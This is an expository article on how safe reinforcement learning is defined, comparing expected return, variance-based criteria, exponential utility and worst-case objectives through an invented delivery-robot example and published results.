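# Definitions of safety in reinforcement learning: return variance, dangerous regions and safe convergence

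## What a reinforcement learning agent maximizes, and where safety comes in

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The program is not given examples of correct decisions, so it must find out by trial which actions earn rewards, and some rewards come only much later. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and to hover model helicopters. The helicopters show why safety became a subject of its own. A program that learns to fly by trial can crash the helicopter while it is learning, and may still crash it occasionally afterwards.

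Research on this problem is called safe reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree on what "safe" means. Some use it to mean that results vary little from one run to the next, others that the program avoids certain situations, and others that training ends in behaviour that respects a limit. A program can have one of these properties without the others.

### States, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, a description of the situation (a robot's position and battery charge, say), and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward $r_t$. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written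 $\pi$, is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the actions. Many tasks, such as games or deliveries, divide into separate runs with a beginning and an end, called episodes.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. A factor below 1 also keeps the return finite when a run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

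The return is a random quantity. The same policy can earn 10 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, because chance plays a part in the environment and sometimes in the policy too. What a standard agent maximizes is the average of this quantity, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the runs that $\pi$ could produce, each weighted by its probability. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the risk-neutral criterion, because it ignores the variance of the outcomes and everything else about their distribution except the mean. (Usage varies: their survey defines "return" as the expected sum. Here the word always means the total of a single run.)

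At the start of training, the agent does not know how the environment will respond, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. In a common method, the agent takes the action that looks best so far on most steps and a random action on the rest. This method does not distinguish random actions that waste a second from ones that destroy the machine. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods do not account for risk, and that random exploration may cause repeated crashes on the helicopter task.

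### Four routes for a delivery robot

A small invented example can distinguish the definitions of safety. A robot delivers one parcel per episode and chooses only its route. LEDGE is a short path along a drop. The robot nearly always arrives quickly, but sometimes it falls, and both it and the parcel are lost. CROWD leads through a busy square, where the robot may get through quickly or wait a long time, but cannot be damaged. DETOUR is longer and always takes the same time. CHUTE is a rubbish chute that delivers the parcel late and destroys the robot.

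| Route | Return, with its probability | Expected return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGE | 10 (0.98) or 0 (0.02) | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| CROWD | 14 (0.5) or 4 (0.5) | 9 | 0 |
| DETOUR | 8 (1) | 8 | 0 |
| CHUTE | 3 (1) | 3 | 1 |

The last column gives the failure probability, the chance that a run wrecks the robot. It is listed separately because the reward does not account for the wreck, although on CHUTE the reward does account for the late parcel.

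LEDGE is the best policy if we judge by expected return alone. Each run returns 10, or 0 if the agent falls. The agent falls in one run in fifty, which lowers the expected return by only 0.2, to 9.8.

### Why an average tolerates rare disasters

A disaster that has probability $p$ and reduces the return by $L$ lowers the expected return by $pL$, so almost any loss has little effect on the expected return if $p$ is small enough. LEDGE would have a higher expected return than CROWD as long as the chance of a fall is below one in ten, and a higher one than DETOUR as long as that chance is below one in five. An agent that maximizes expected return and wrecks a robot every eleventh delivery is therefore doing what its designers asked, and more training would not stop the wrecks.

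The designers could correct the reward by making it large and negative for a fall, since a robot is worth more than nothing. This works up to a point. If a fall returns $-k$ instead of 0, the expected return of LEDGE is $9.8 - 0.02k$, and CROWD overtakes it once $k$ exceeds 40. But the penalty only sets how falls trade off against fast deliveries. Suppose the designers set it at 50, and the ledge then turns out to be sturdier than they thought, with one fall in a thousand. LEDGE again has the higher expected return, at 9.94, but the reward doesn't specify whether one wreck per thousand deliveries is acceptable. To get a particular failure rate from a penalty, the designers would need to know beforehand the probabilities that the agent is supposed to learn.

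Someone sending medicine that spoils may prefer DETOUR's certain 8 to CROWD's coin toss, and no penalty for falling can produce that preference. Neither route ever causes a fall, so the penalty leaves CROWD's average one point higher. For a single decision, the designers can put DETOUR ahead by rewarding the logarithm of each total, but this generally fails over many steps. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied which tasks can be expressed by a single number per step that depends only on what happens at that step. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for risk-sensitive tasks and found that most such tasks do not meet them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a reason. An agent that cares about risk may have to act differently in the same state depending on how much it has already earned, while an agent that maximizes an expected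 sum of such rewards never needs that memory. When every optimal policy for a goal requires memory, no reward of this kind has the same optimal policies.

Another reply is that the agent doesn't look far enough ahead. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a different delivery robot, which earns 100 points per delivery and loses one per time step. Its direct route takes 10 steps and passes through a crowd (dangerous here, unlike the harmless CROWD above), where there is a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot for good. Its safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it is almost certain to be destroyed eventually. A longer view helps here, because a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips, and scoring each trip by itself ignores that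 loss. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total without discounting.

That cure does not always work, and in a second example from Baumann and colleagues, a longer run makes matters worse. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the total and tails takes away 40%, so the mean grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The mean is 110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the mean is about 13,150, but the median player, with fifty heads and fifty tails, has about 0.5 left. A tiny share of extremely lucky runs produces the high mean. In a simulation of ten players who staked everything, all ten ended near zero. A standard learning algorithm trained on the game found policies that lost less but still lost money. Baumann and Noorani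 (2023) had already warned more generally, in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, that a policy that maximizes the expectation can be one that almost surely ends in catastrophe on any single long run.

So a better reward or a longer horizon fixes some cases, and both are worth trying first, but neither guarantees safety. Anyone who wants a bound on how often the robot falls, or on how badly a run can go, has to write that bound into the problem.

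### A definition with two gaps in it

The most cited definition of safe reinforcement learning comes from García and Fernández. In it, the agent learns to maximize expected return on problems where designers also need it to perform reasonably well "and/or" obey safety constraints. This requirement applies to "learning and/or deployment". The two uses of "and/or" leave open whether safety means tolerable performance, obedience to constraints, or both, and whether it applies while the agent learns, once it is in use, or both. The definition therefore covers an algorithm that wrecks many robots in training but none afterwards, as well as one that never wrecks any.

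The 2015 definition is loose because it had to cover a literature with little agreement on the term, and later surveys have found no more. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "heavily overloaded" and count four meanings: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and readiness to accept human intervention. They judge the 2015 wording the most generic available and add the last two meanings to it to form their own definition. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents several definitions. In one, a safe agent never reaches states that people have labeled unsafe; in another, it must always be able to return to states it has visited, so that its mistakes are reversible. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) mapped 72 papers published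 between 2017 and 2022 in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* and found no general definition of risk either. Even definitions that look alike may not be equivalent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a constraint on a suitably chosen reward can guarantee that an agent stays inside a safe set for a whole run with a given probability, but that the two requirements are not the same.

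A more recent definition is stricter because it replaces the second "and/or" with "and". *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as high reward with constraints that hold "during training and deployment". Yet the survey's central optimization problem, which it describes as the standard formulation, limits the expected cost of the policy that solves it and contains no term for the policies the agent runs during training.

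García and Fernández divided the methods of their day into two families. The first changes the objective by replacing expected return with the worst possible return, subtracting a measure of risk such as the variance, or adding constraints. The second keeps the objective but changes how the agent explores. In these methods, the designers supply initial knowledge or demonstrations, a teacher gives advice, or a measure of risk guides which actions the agent tries. They acknowledge that the families overlap, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently.

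This classification doesn't show a user what a given algorithm guarantees, though it is a good way to sort algorithms. An agent with a cautious objective can still do harm while it learns which actions are safe. The objective in one method from the first family subtracts the probability of ending in an error state. García and Fernández note that the agent estimates this probability by repeatedly visiting error states, which are crashes if the agent is flying a helicopter.

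Two questions clarify the promise, one for each "and/or". The first is which quantity the method keeps within bounds. This may be the variance of the return, the size of the worst returns, the chance of entering a dangerous state, or the expected total of some recorded cost, and the ranking of the four routes depends on which is used. A 1% limit on the probability of failure excludes LEDGE and CHUTE, while a 5% limit excludes only CHUTE and makes LEDGE the best policy again. Requiring a return of at least 8 on every run leaves only DETOUR.

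The second question is whether the bound holds only for the final policy or for every policy the agent runs. A proof that training converges to a safe policy covers only the final one. The difference is clearest on CHUTE. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues distinguish risk that comes from chance in the environment from risk that comes from the agent's ignorance, and CHUTE has only the second kind. Its result is certain, so a robot that knows the result will never go there. LEDGE stays dangerous however much the robot knows about it. A new robot that picks its first route at random has a failure probability of 25.5%, nearly all of it from CHUTE. If training then settles on DETOUR, the final policy is safe, but some robots will have failed on CHUTE during training.

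## Safety as low variance of the return

A medicine shipper who prefers DETOUR's certain 8 to CROWD's coin toss cares about how much the return varies. Some researchers build this preference into the problem by defining a policy as safe if its return changes little from one run to the next.

The variance of the return is the average squared distance between the return of a run and the expected return:

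$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[(R - J(\pi))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R^2] - J(\pi)^2$$

On LEDGE, 98% of runs have a return 0.2 above the mean of 9.8 and 2% have a return 9.8 below it, so the variance is $0.98 \times 0.04 + 0.02 \times 96.04 = 1.96$. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the reward.

| Route | Expected return | Variance | Standard deviation |
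|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGE | 9.8 | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| CROWD | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| DETOUR | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| CHUTE | 3 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure CROWD is by far the riskiest route, although it never damages the robot. CHUTE ties with DETOUR as the safest, although it destroys the robot every time. Variance depends only on how much the return differs between runs, so it cannot distinguish CHUTE from DETOUR, which each give the same return on every run. Only their expected returns, 8 and 3, distinguish them.

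### Steady totals and steady rewards

A policy can have a steady total and very unsteady rewards. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, describe an environment without any chance in it, where the agent repeats one of two actions. Either action brings alternating losses and gains that cancel after discounting, so the return is always 0 and so is its variance. But the swings are ten times as large with one action as with the other. To measure this, they define the reward volatility, the variance of single-step rewards:

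$$\nu_\pi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d_\pi}\left[\left(r(s,a) - (1-\gamma)J(\pi)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $d_\pi$ weights each state and action by how often the policy visits it, with early visits counting for more. $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ is the average reward per step under the same weights. The calm action has volatility $1/\gamma$ and the wild one $100/\gamma$ (about 1.1 and 111 when $\gamma$ is 0.9). If the wild action yields even slightly more total reward, an agent that penalizes only the variance of the return will always take it.

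Bisi and colleagues have traders in mind, who must get through each day's losses even if the year ends well. They also prove a link between the two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(R) \le \frac{\nu_\pi^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Low volatility therefore limits the variance of the return, but the bound may be loose because its factor is 10,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The two actions show that volatility can be high even when the variance of the return is low.

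Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, argue that volatility is a poor substitute for the variance of the return. In their maze, one path to the goal has no randomness. Raising the reward at the goal from 10 to 20 keeps the return along this path certain but increases the variance of its single-step rewards from 10 to about 36.4. An agent that minimizes volatility would then have a reason to avoid the goal. The same would apply to such an agent on DETOUR if it earned nothing until it handed over the parcel and then earned 8. Volatility is the right measure if somebody is exposed to the intermediate results, as a trader is. For deliveries, it mostly penalizes how the designers spread the reward over time.

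### Computing the variance of a given policy

The variance of the return has a recursion much like the one for the expected return. Suppose that the policy is fixed, that state $x$ gives reward $r(x)$, and that the next state is $y$ with probability $P(y|x)$. The return from $x$ is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state, $R_x = r(x) + \gamma R_y$. Squaring both sides gives

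$$R_x^2 = r(x)^2 + 2\gamma\, r(x) R_y + \gamma^2 R_y^2$$

Now take averages. Write $J(x)$ for the expected return from $x$ and $M(x)$ for the second moment, the expected square of that return:

$$M(x) = r(x)^2 + 2\gamma\, r(x) \sum_y P(y|x) J(y) + \gamma^2 \sum_y P(y|x) M(y)$$

The variance from $x$ is $V(x) = M(x) - J(x)^2$. Since $J(x) = r(x) + \gamma \sum_y P(y|x) J(y)$, the terms with $r(x)$ cancel and leave

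$$V(x) = \gamma^2 \left[\sum_y P(y|x) V(y) + \sum_y P(y|x) J(y)^2 - \Big(\sum_y P(y|x) J(y)\Big)^2\right]$$

The first sum is the variance still to come after the next step. The other two terms measure how much the values of the possible next states vary. On LEDGE, we can treat the walk as one undiscounted step that leads to "delivered", worth 10, or "fallen", worth 0. Nothing after that step is uncertain, so the first sum is 0 and the other two terms give $98 - 96.04 = 1.96$, as before.

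Matthew Sobel published equations of this kind for discounted returns in 1982. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) derived the version for undiscounted episodes in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*. For a known environment and a fixed policy, the variance is the solution of an easily solved set of linear equations, one per state. Finding the best policy under a criterion that includes variance is much harder.

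### Penalty, cap and exponential utility

One way to use variance is to subtract a multiple of it from the expected return, as Harry Markowitz did for investment portfolios in 1952:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_\pi(R)$$

Of the four routes, LEDGE scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.92, and DETOUR scores highest above that. CROWD never scores highest, because LEDGE has both a higher mean and a lower variance. $\lambda$ must be chosen with care because its effect depends on the units of reward. Luo and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the mean by $c$ but the variance by $c^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, LEDGE scores 8.82 and DETOUR scores 8. If we count the same rewards in tenths of a point, LEDGE scores $98 - 0.5 \times 196 = 0$ and DETOUR scores 80.

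Another way is to cap the variance, which avoids setting an exchange rate between mean and variance:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Var}_\pi(R) \le b$$

A policy is feasible if the variance of its return is at most $b$. A cap of 2 allows LEDGE, so the selected route is the same as without a cap, and one robot in fifty still falls. A cap of 1 excludes LEDGE, so DETOUR is selected. In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Weng (2021) let the user bound the variance, the average of the worst returns or the probability of reaching bad states, and they aim for the chosen bound to hold both during and after training.

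The third use comes from Howard and Matheson, who proposed in 1972 that the agent maximize an exponential utility. In the form that García and Fernández give,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[e^{\beta R}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}_\pi(R) + O(\beta^2)$$

where $O(\beta^2)$ stands for terms that hardly matter when $\beta$ is close to zero. A negative $\beta$ subtracts variance, so it makes the agent risk-averse, and a positive $\beta$ makes it seek risk. García and Fernández contradict themselves on this. Their general definition attaches risk aversion to positive $\beta$, and their comment on this formula attaches it to negative $\beta$. For this formula the comment is right. Conventions differ in the literature, partly because some authors minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019), for instance,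 a positive factor means aversion to risk, and larger factors led to investment portfolios with lower variance and also lower average returns.

The two-term expansion is accurate for mild aversion. At $\beta = -0.1$ the exact utility is 9.66 for LEDGE and 7.80 for CROWD, and the expansion gives 9.70 and 7.75. It becomes inaccurate with stronger aversion. The expansion predicts that DETOUR overtakes LEDGE at a $\beta$ of about $-1.84$, but this happens at about $-0.42$, because the exponential gives the rare return of 0 far more weight than the variance does. At $\beta = -1$ the exact utility is higher for CROWD (4.69) than for LEDGE (3.91), an order that no variance penalty can produce. García and Fernández write that all the exponential approaches equate risk with variance, but this holds only when $\beta$ is near zero.

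Exponential utility also has a computational advantage. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent with this objective does not need to track the reward it has already collected, and that a modified version of the usual recursion finds the optimal policy. Tamar and colleagues still chose variance, because they thought people understand it well and have no intuition for what a given $\beta$ means. García and Fernández (2015) list practical drawbacks of exponential utility, including optimal policies that change over time and a lack of suitable learning algorithms. Work on the algorithms continues, for example in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026).

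### What low variance secures

Variance is the right measure for the medicine shipper, who needs a low standard deviation to promise an arrival time and keep the promise. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give two more cases. A fund manager must answer for one year's result and can't wait for the average of many years. A manufacturer that deposits material on a surface wants to deposit a lot, but also wants all the components to be alike.

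Designers can also compute the variance from the rewards they already have, without labeling any state as dangerous or recording a separate cost signal. If a hazard nobody thought of makes returns erratic, the variance will rise.

A low variance even limits the chance of a bad run. By Cantelli's inequality, a return with mean $J$ and variance $V$ ends $k$ or more below its mean with probability at most

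$$\frac{V}{V + k^2}$$

For a return of 0 on LEDGE, $k$ is 9.8 and the bound is $1.96/(1.96 + 96.04) = 0.02$, which equals the exact probability. The mean and variance of LEDGE are therefore enough to show that the chance of a return of 0 or less is at most one in fifty.

### Good surprises, rare disasters and certain ones

Suppose another route is just like DETOUR, except that in one run out of fifty the customer adds a tip of 10. The returns are 8 and 18, the mean is 8.2, and the variance is 1.96, the same as LEDGE's. A variance cap of 1 excludes this route and keeps DETOUR, although the new route never earns less. A variance penalty also favors DETOUR once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.1. García and Fernández list this among the limitations of variance, which treats gains and losses alike. Rejecting the new route is hard to defend on grounds of safety, and a shipper who wants punctuality would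 hardly mind a tip either.

They also warn that variance can understate rare but severe events. If a disaster has probability $p$ and reduces the return by $L$, it adds about $p(1-p)L^2$ to the variance of an otherwise steady return. Because the loss is squared, large losses weigh more in the variance than in the mean, which drops by only $pL$. Yet a one-in-a-million disaster that reduces the return by 1,000 adds only about 1 to the variance, so a policy that risks it could still meet a variance cap of 2. The variance alone also cannot distinguish this risk from harmless fluctuations that add the same variance.

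Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the variance can fall as disaster becomes more likely. The factor is largest when $p$ is one half and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. If the ledge crumbled until the robot fell in half of all runs, the variance would rise to 25, but if the robot fell in 98% of runs, the variance would return to 1.96. With CHUTE, the fall is certain and the variance is zero. García and Fernández credit Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) with the general objection that variance is unsuitable wherever a policy with small variance can carry a large risk.

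A method that considers the mean return as well as the variance would reject CHUTE, but only because the parcel arrives late, which lowers the mean to 3. If the chute delivered on time for a return of 9, a method that caps the variance at 1 would select CHUTE over DETOUR, and the robot would be destroyed on every delivery.

A better answer is that all these examples leave the wreck out of the reward. Variance does reflect falls if the reward penalizes them. If a fall returns −1,000 instead of 0, the mean of LEDGE becomes $9.8 - 20 = -10.2$ and its variance becomes $0.98 \times 0.02 \times 1010^2$, about 19,994, far above any cap in this section. The expected return alone would then have ruled LEDGE out. Variance matters more when the penalty is smaller. If a fall returns −20, LEDGE still has the best mean, at 9.4, but its variance is 17.64, nine times its value when a fall returns 0.

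Penalties combined with a limit on variance can give a strong guarantee. Suppose a fall gives a return of −1,000. By Cantelli's inequality, any policy with an expected return of at least 8 and a variance of at most 1 then has a less than one-in-a-million chance of a fall. If we knew only the mean, and that no run returns more than 14, we could only show that the chance is at most about six in a thousand. Unlike with a plain penalty, designers can state this requirement without knowing how likely falls are.

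This reply loses some of the definition's original appeal, because someone must now identify each kind of disaster and assign it a penalty. It also assumes that we know the true variance. If an agent estimates the variance from its own runs, the estimate won't reflect falls until the agent has fallen at least once, unless someone supplies that information another way.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

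With ordinary rewards, an agent can act optimally by considering only the present state, and a computer can find an optimal policy by working backwards from the end. This method fails when variance matters, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a small example. In the first stage, the agent may take a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the gamble, it can collect a further reward of 1 or decline it. If the cap on variance is zero, the best policy takes the gamble, then collects the extra reward after losing and declines it after winning, so the total is always 1. An agent that does not remember the result of the gamble has to avoid the gamble, so its total is 0.

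An agent that aims for low variance in its return may turn down a free reward because it has been lucky so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis call such policies counterintuitive and note that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may even seek out losses later.

A random choice between two routes can violate a variance cap that each route satisfies. Suppose the robot chooses LEDGE with probability 0.7 and DETOUR otherwise. Its return has mean 9.26 and second moment $0.7 \times 98 + 0.3 \times 64 = 87.8$, so the variance is $87.8 - 9.26^2$, or about 2.05. This exceeds the variance of either route because switching between routes with different means adds variance. Under a cap of 2, both routes are feasible but this mixture is not. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, so the policies that satisfy the cap form a non-convex set. A mixture satisfies the cap only if its probability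 of choosing LEDGE is at most about 0.64 or at least about 0.97.

Choosing the route at random can also raise the expected return under a cap on variance. With a cap of 1, a robot that takes LEDGE in about 22% of runs and DETOUR in the rest has an expected return of 8.4, which is higher than if it always took DETOUR. No penalty on variance would select this mixture, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because a mixture's penalized score is never higher than that of the better pure route. A cap and a penalty can therefore lead to different policies, even though authors often convert one into the other.

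Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has a return with a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. This means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The result holds for policies that use the current state and the reward collected so far, and for policies that use the whole history. For policies that use only the time and the current state, the problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that it remains hard even if all the numbers in it are small. Both results hold with or without random choices.

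Their first proof builds a decision problem from the old puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. A coin flip decides whether the run ends at once with a total of 0 or passes through one state per number, where the agent adds that number to its total or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if the total is 0 in the second case too. For the list 3, 5 and 8, the agent can get 0 by adding 3 and 5 and subtracting 8. Finding such a split can take far too long for long lists of large numbers, so finding a zero-variance policy can too.

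The proofs concern the worst cases, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis also showed how to approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance. The second moment of a mixture is the average of the second moments, as in the calculation above, and the same is true of the mean. The pairs of mean and second moment that policies can achieve therefore form a convex set, provided that the policies may use random choices and the reward collected so far. Standard linear programming can search that set to find the approximations, in a manageable time if the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size.

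Exact solutions remain rare. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the field as lacking an efficient approach for total rewards over a fixed number of steps, and aims to provide one. The problem is easier in settings with special structure, such as linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering model in which the system responds linearly and the cost is quadratic. For this setting, *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (2026) derives a formula for the variance and a method with guarantees of stability and convergence, although the usual proofs for gradient methods do not apply.

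### Learning with variance and its substitutes

Most learning algorithms find only a locally good policy. A policy-gradient method represents the policy with adjustable parameters, uses sampled runs to estimate which small change to them would improve the objective, and makes that change. The gradient of the variance contains the product of the expected return and its gradient, and a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of that product. One remedy is double sampling, which estimates the two factors from separate sets of runs. Tamar and colleagues instead kept running estimates of the return's mean and variance and updated them faster than the policy. They added a penalty that grows with the square of any amount by which the variance exceeds the cap, and proved that the parameters converge to a local optimum of the penalized objective.

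The guarantee is only local, which matters because the feasible set has a gap. Suppose a robot starts on DETOUR under a cap of 2 and slowly takes LEDGE more often. With a strong penalty, it gets stuck taking LEDGE about 64% of the time, with an expected return of 9.15, although always taking LEDGE is feasible and has an expected return of 9.8. The theorem also covers only the end of training. Policies used during training can exceed the cap, and even the final policy meets it exactly only in the limit as the penalty grows without bound.

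In 2012, Tamar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated investor, who could hold a safe asset with fixed interest or buy a risky one that paid varying interest, locked the money up for a time and might default. The policy that maximized the average return took more risk and earned more than the one with a variance cap of 20. A third policy maximized the Sharpe ratio, a common financial measure that divides the mean by the standard deviation. It almost never bought the risky asset, and Tamar and colleagues suggested that other measures might be more prudent. This extreme caution may be because the ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Among the four routes, LEDGE has a ratio of 7, but even CHUTE would beat it if CHUTE's return varied very slightly.

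Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Safe option-critic*, use a different signal, the temporal-difference error. This is the gap between the agent's estimate of a state's value and a revised estimate one step later, after it has received a reward. Their agent chooses among options, which are short sub-policies with their own stopping rules, and loses score in proportion to the expected squared error at the start of an option:

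$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0, w_0) - \psi\, \delta^2\right]$$

Here $Q(s_0, w_0)$ is the expected return from starting state $s_0$ with option $w_0$, $\delta$ is the error, and $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty. In their grid world, the "unsafe" states are slippery patches of ice with variable rewards. They report a lower variance of the return in this grid world and in other tasks, including three Atari games. However, the average error approaches zero only once learning has settled. Before then, a large error may just mean that the agent has not learned enough. Afterwards, a robot that has learned about CHUTE thoroughly makes no errors about it, so the penalty does not deter the robot from going there.

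Luo and colleagues wanted a measure less sensitive to the scale of the reward than variance. They chose the Gini deviation, half the average distance between the returns of two independent runs:

$$D(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[|R_1 - R_2|\right]$$

It is 0.196 for LEDGE, 2.5 for CROWD and 0 for the other two. Because it does not square the distances, ten times the reward gives ten times the deviation, so a change of units no longer changes which policy is best. (Their paper states that the variance is always at least $\sqrt{3}$ times the Gini deviation. The inequality actually holds for the standard deviation.)

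They compared the methods in a maze with two paths to the goal. The shorter path crossed a square whose reward was −15, −1 or 13 at random, with an average of −1, the same as for any other step. The other path was slightly longer and had no randomness. When they doubled the reward at the goal from 20 to 40, the variance-based methods did worse at finding the steady path, although that path's return had zero variance both times. In a simulated moon landing with a noisy bonus on the right, those methods failed to learn a reasonable policy. The agent with the Gini deviation landed more often on the left and earned about as much as an agent without any risk term. However, the Gini deviation method needs many complete runs for each update.

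These 2023 results are good evidence that the Gini deviation is easier to optimize, but weaker evidence about safety, because the "risk" in every task is noise that the experimenters added to the reward. Landing on the noisy side of the pad, for example, does no damage. The Gini deviation also has the other weaknesses of variance, since it treats a tip like a loss and gives CHUTE a perfect score. When a fall returns −1,000, the Gini deviation of LEDGE is about 20, while its variance is nearly 20,000, so a designer who relies on squaring to give disasters more weight would lose that effect.

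*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) still starts from the mean return minus a multiple of its variance, and subtracts an estimate of the spread in every update of the agent's value estimates. The method clips this estimate, which guarantees that repeated updates lead to a single solution. However, beyond the clipping point a greater spread no longer adds to the penalty, even though a spread that large may well be a sign of disaster.

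Other researchers now use aversion to variance to improve performance. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) trains agents on recorded data and gives less weight to learning targets that vary a lot, since these are unreliable. In one simulated maze with teleporters, an agent that used the plain expectation succeeded 38% of the time, one that used exponential utility 44%, and one that used the average of the worst returns 54%. The paper reports that its own reweighting of the whole distribution did better than all three and better than a variance penalty. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and the 54% has a spread of 16 points, so the order of the alternatives is uncertain.

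## Safety as protection against the worst outcomes

Someone who worries only about bad runs can use a measure that, unlike variance, ignores the good ones. The most cautious such measure is the worst-case criterion, which judges a policy by the lowest return that any of its runs could produce:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} R(w)$$

Here $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the return of run $w$. The formula contains no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million run counts as much as a common one.

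DETOUR is the best of the four routes by this criterion, with a worst return of 8, followed by CROWD with 4, CHUTE with 3 and LEDGE with 0. CHUTE always destroys the robot, while LEDGE destroys it once in fifty runs, but CHUTE ranks higher because a fall from the ledge also loses the parcel.

### Bad luck in a known environment

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this criterion to a field that had mostly ignored alternatives to the expected return. García and Fernández reproduce his example, which has three states and two policies, $\pi$ and $\mu$:

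| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | $311 + 2\gamma$ | $44 + 2\gamma$ |
| $\mu$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ |

An agent that maximizes expected return chooses $\pi$, which earns one point more than $\mu$ on average but can end a run 266 points below what $\mu$ always earns. Under the worst-case criterion, $\mu$ is best. The discount factor does not affect the comparison, since $2\gamma$ appears in every entry.

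Heger also gave a learning algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and moves it a little towards each new observation. Heger's version, $\hat{Q}$-learning, keeps the lowest value seen so far:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t),\; r_t + \gamma \max_a \hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a)\right)$$

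The estimate can fall but never rise, so it has to start high. Suppose it starts at 20 for every route and the robot always takes the route with the highest estimate. The robot will try CHUTE once and be wrecked. A replacement robot with the same estimates will keep using LEDGE, whose estimate is 10 after a successful delivery, until it is wrecked too. LEDGE's estimate drops to 0 only after that wreck, and it stays there.

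According to García and Fernández, Gaskett tested $\hat{Q}$-learning in 2003 on a simulated cliff where actions had random effects. The agent was so pessimistic that it never reached the goal, and he concluded that such pessimism can do more harm than good. A likely reason is that a long enough run of unlucky moves could take the agent over the edge from almost anywhere. Every action then has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the ones that lead to the goal.

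Gaskett's compromise was $\beta$-pessimistic Q-learning, which mixes the best and the worst next action:

$$Q_\beta(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q_\beta(s_t,a_t) + \eta\left[r_t + \gamma\Big((1-\beta)\max_a Q_\beta(s_{t+1},a) + \beta \min_a Q_\beta(s_{t+1},a)\Big) - Q_\beta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. (The survey omits the final $-Q_\beta(s_t,a_t)$, but the estimates would generally not converge without it.) With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. With $\beta = 0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as under Heger's rule, but it did reach the goal in some cases.

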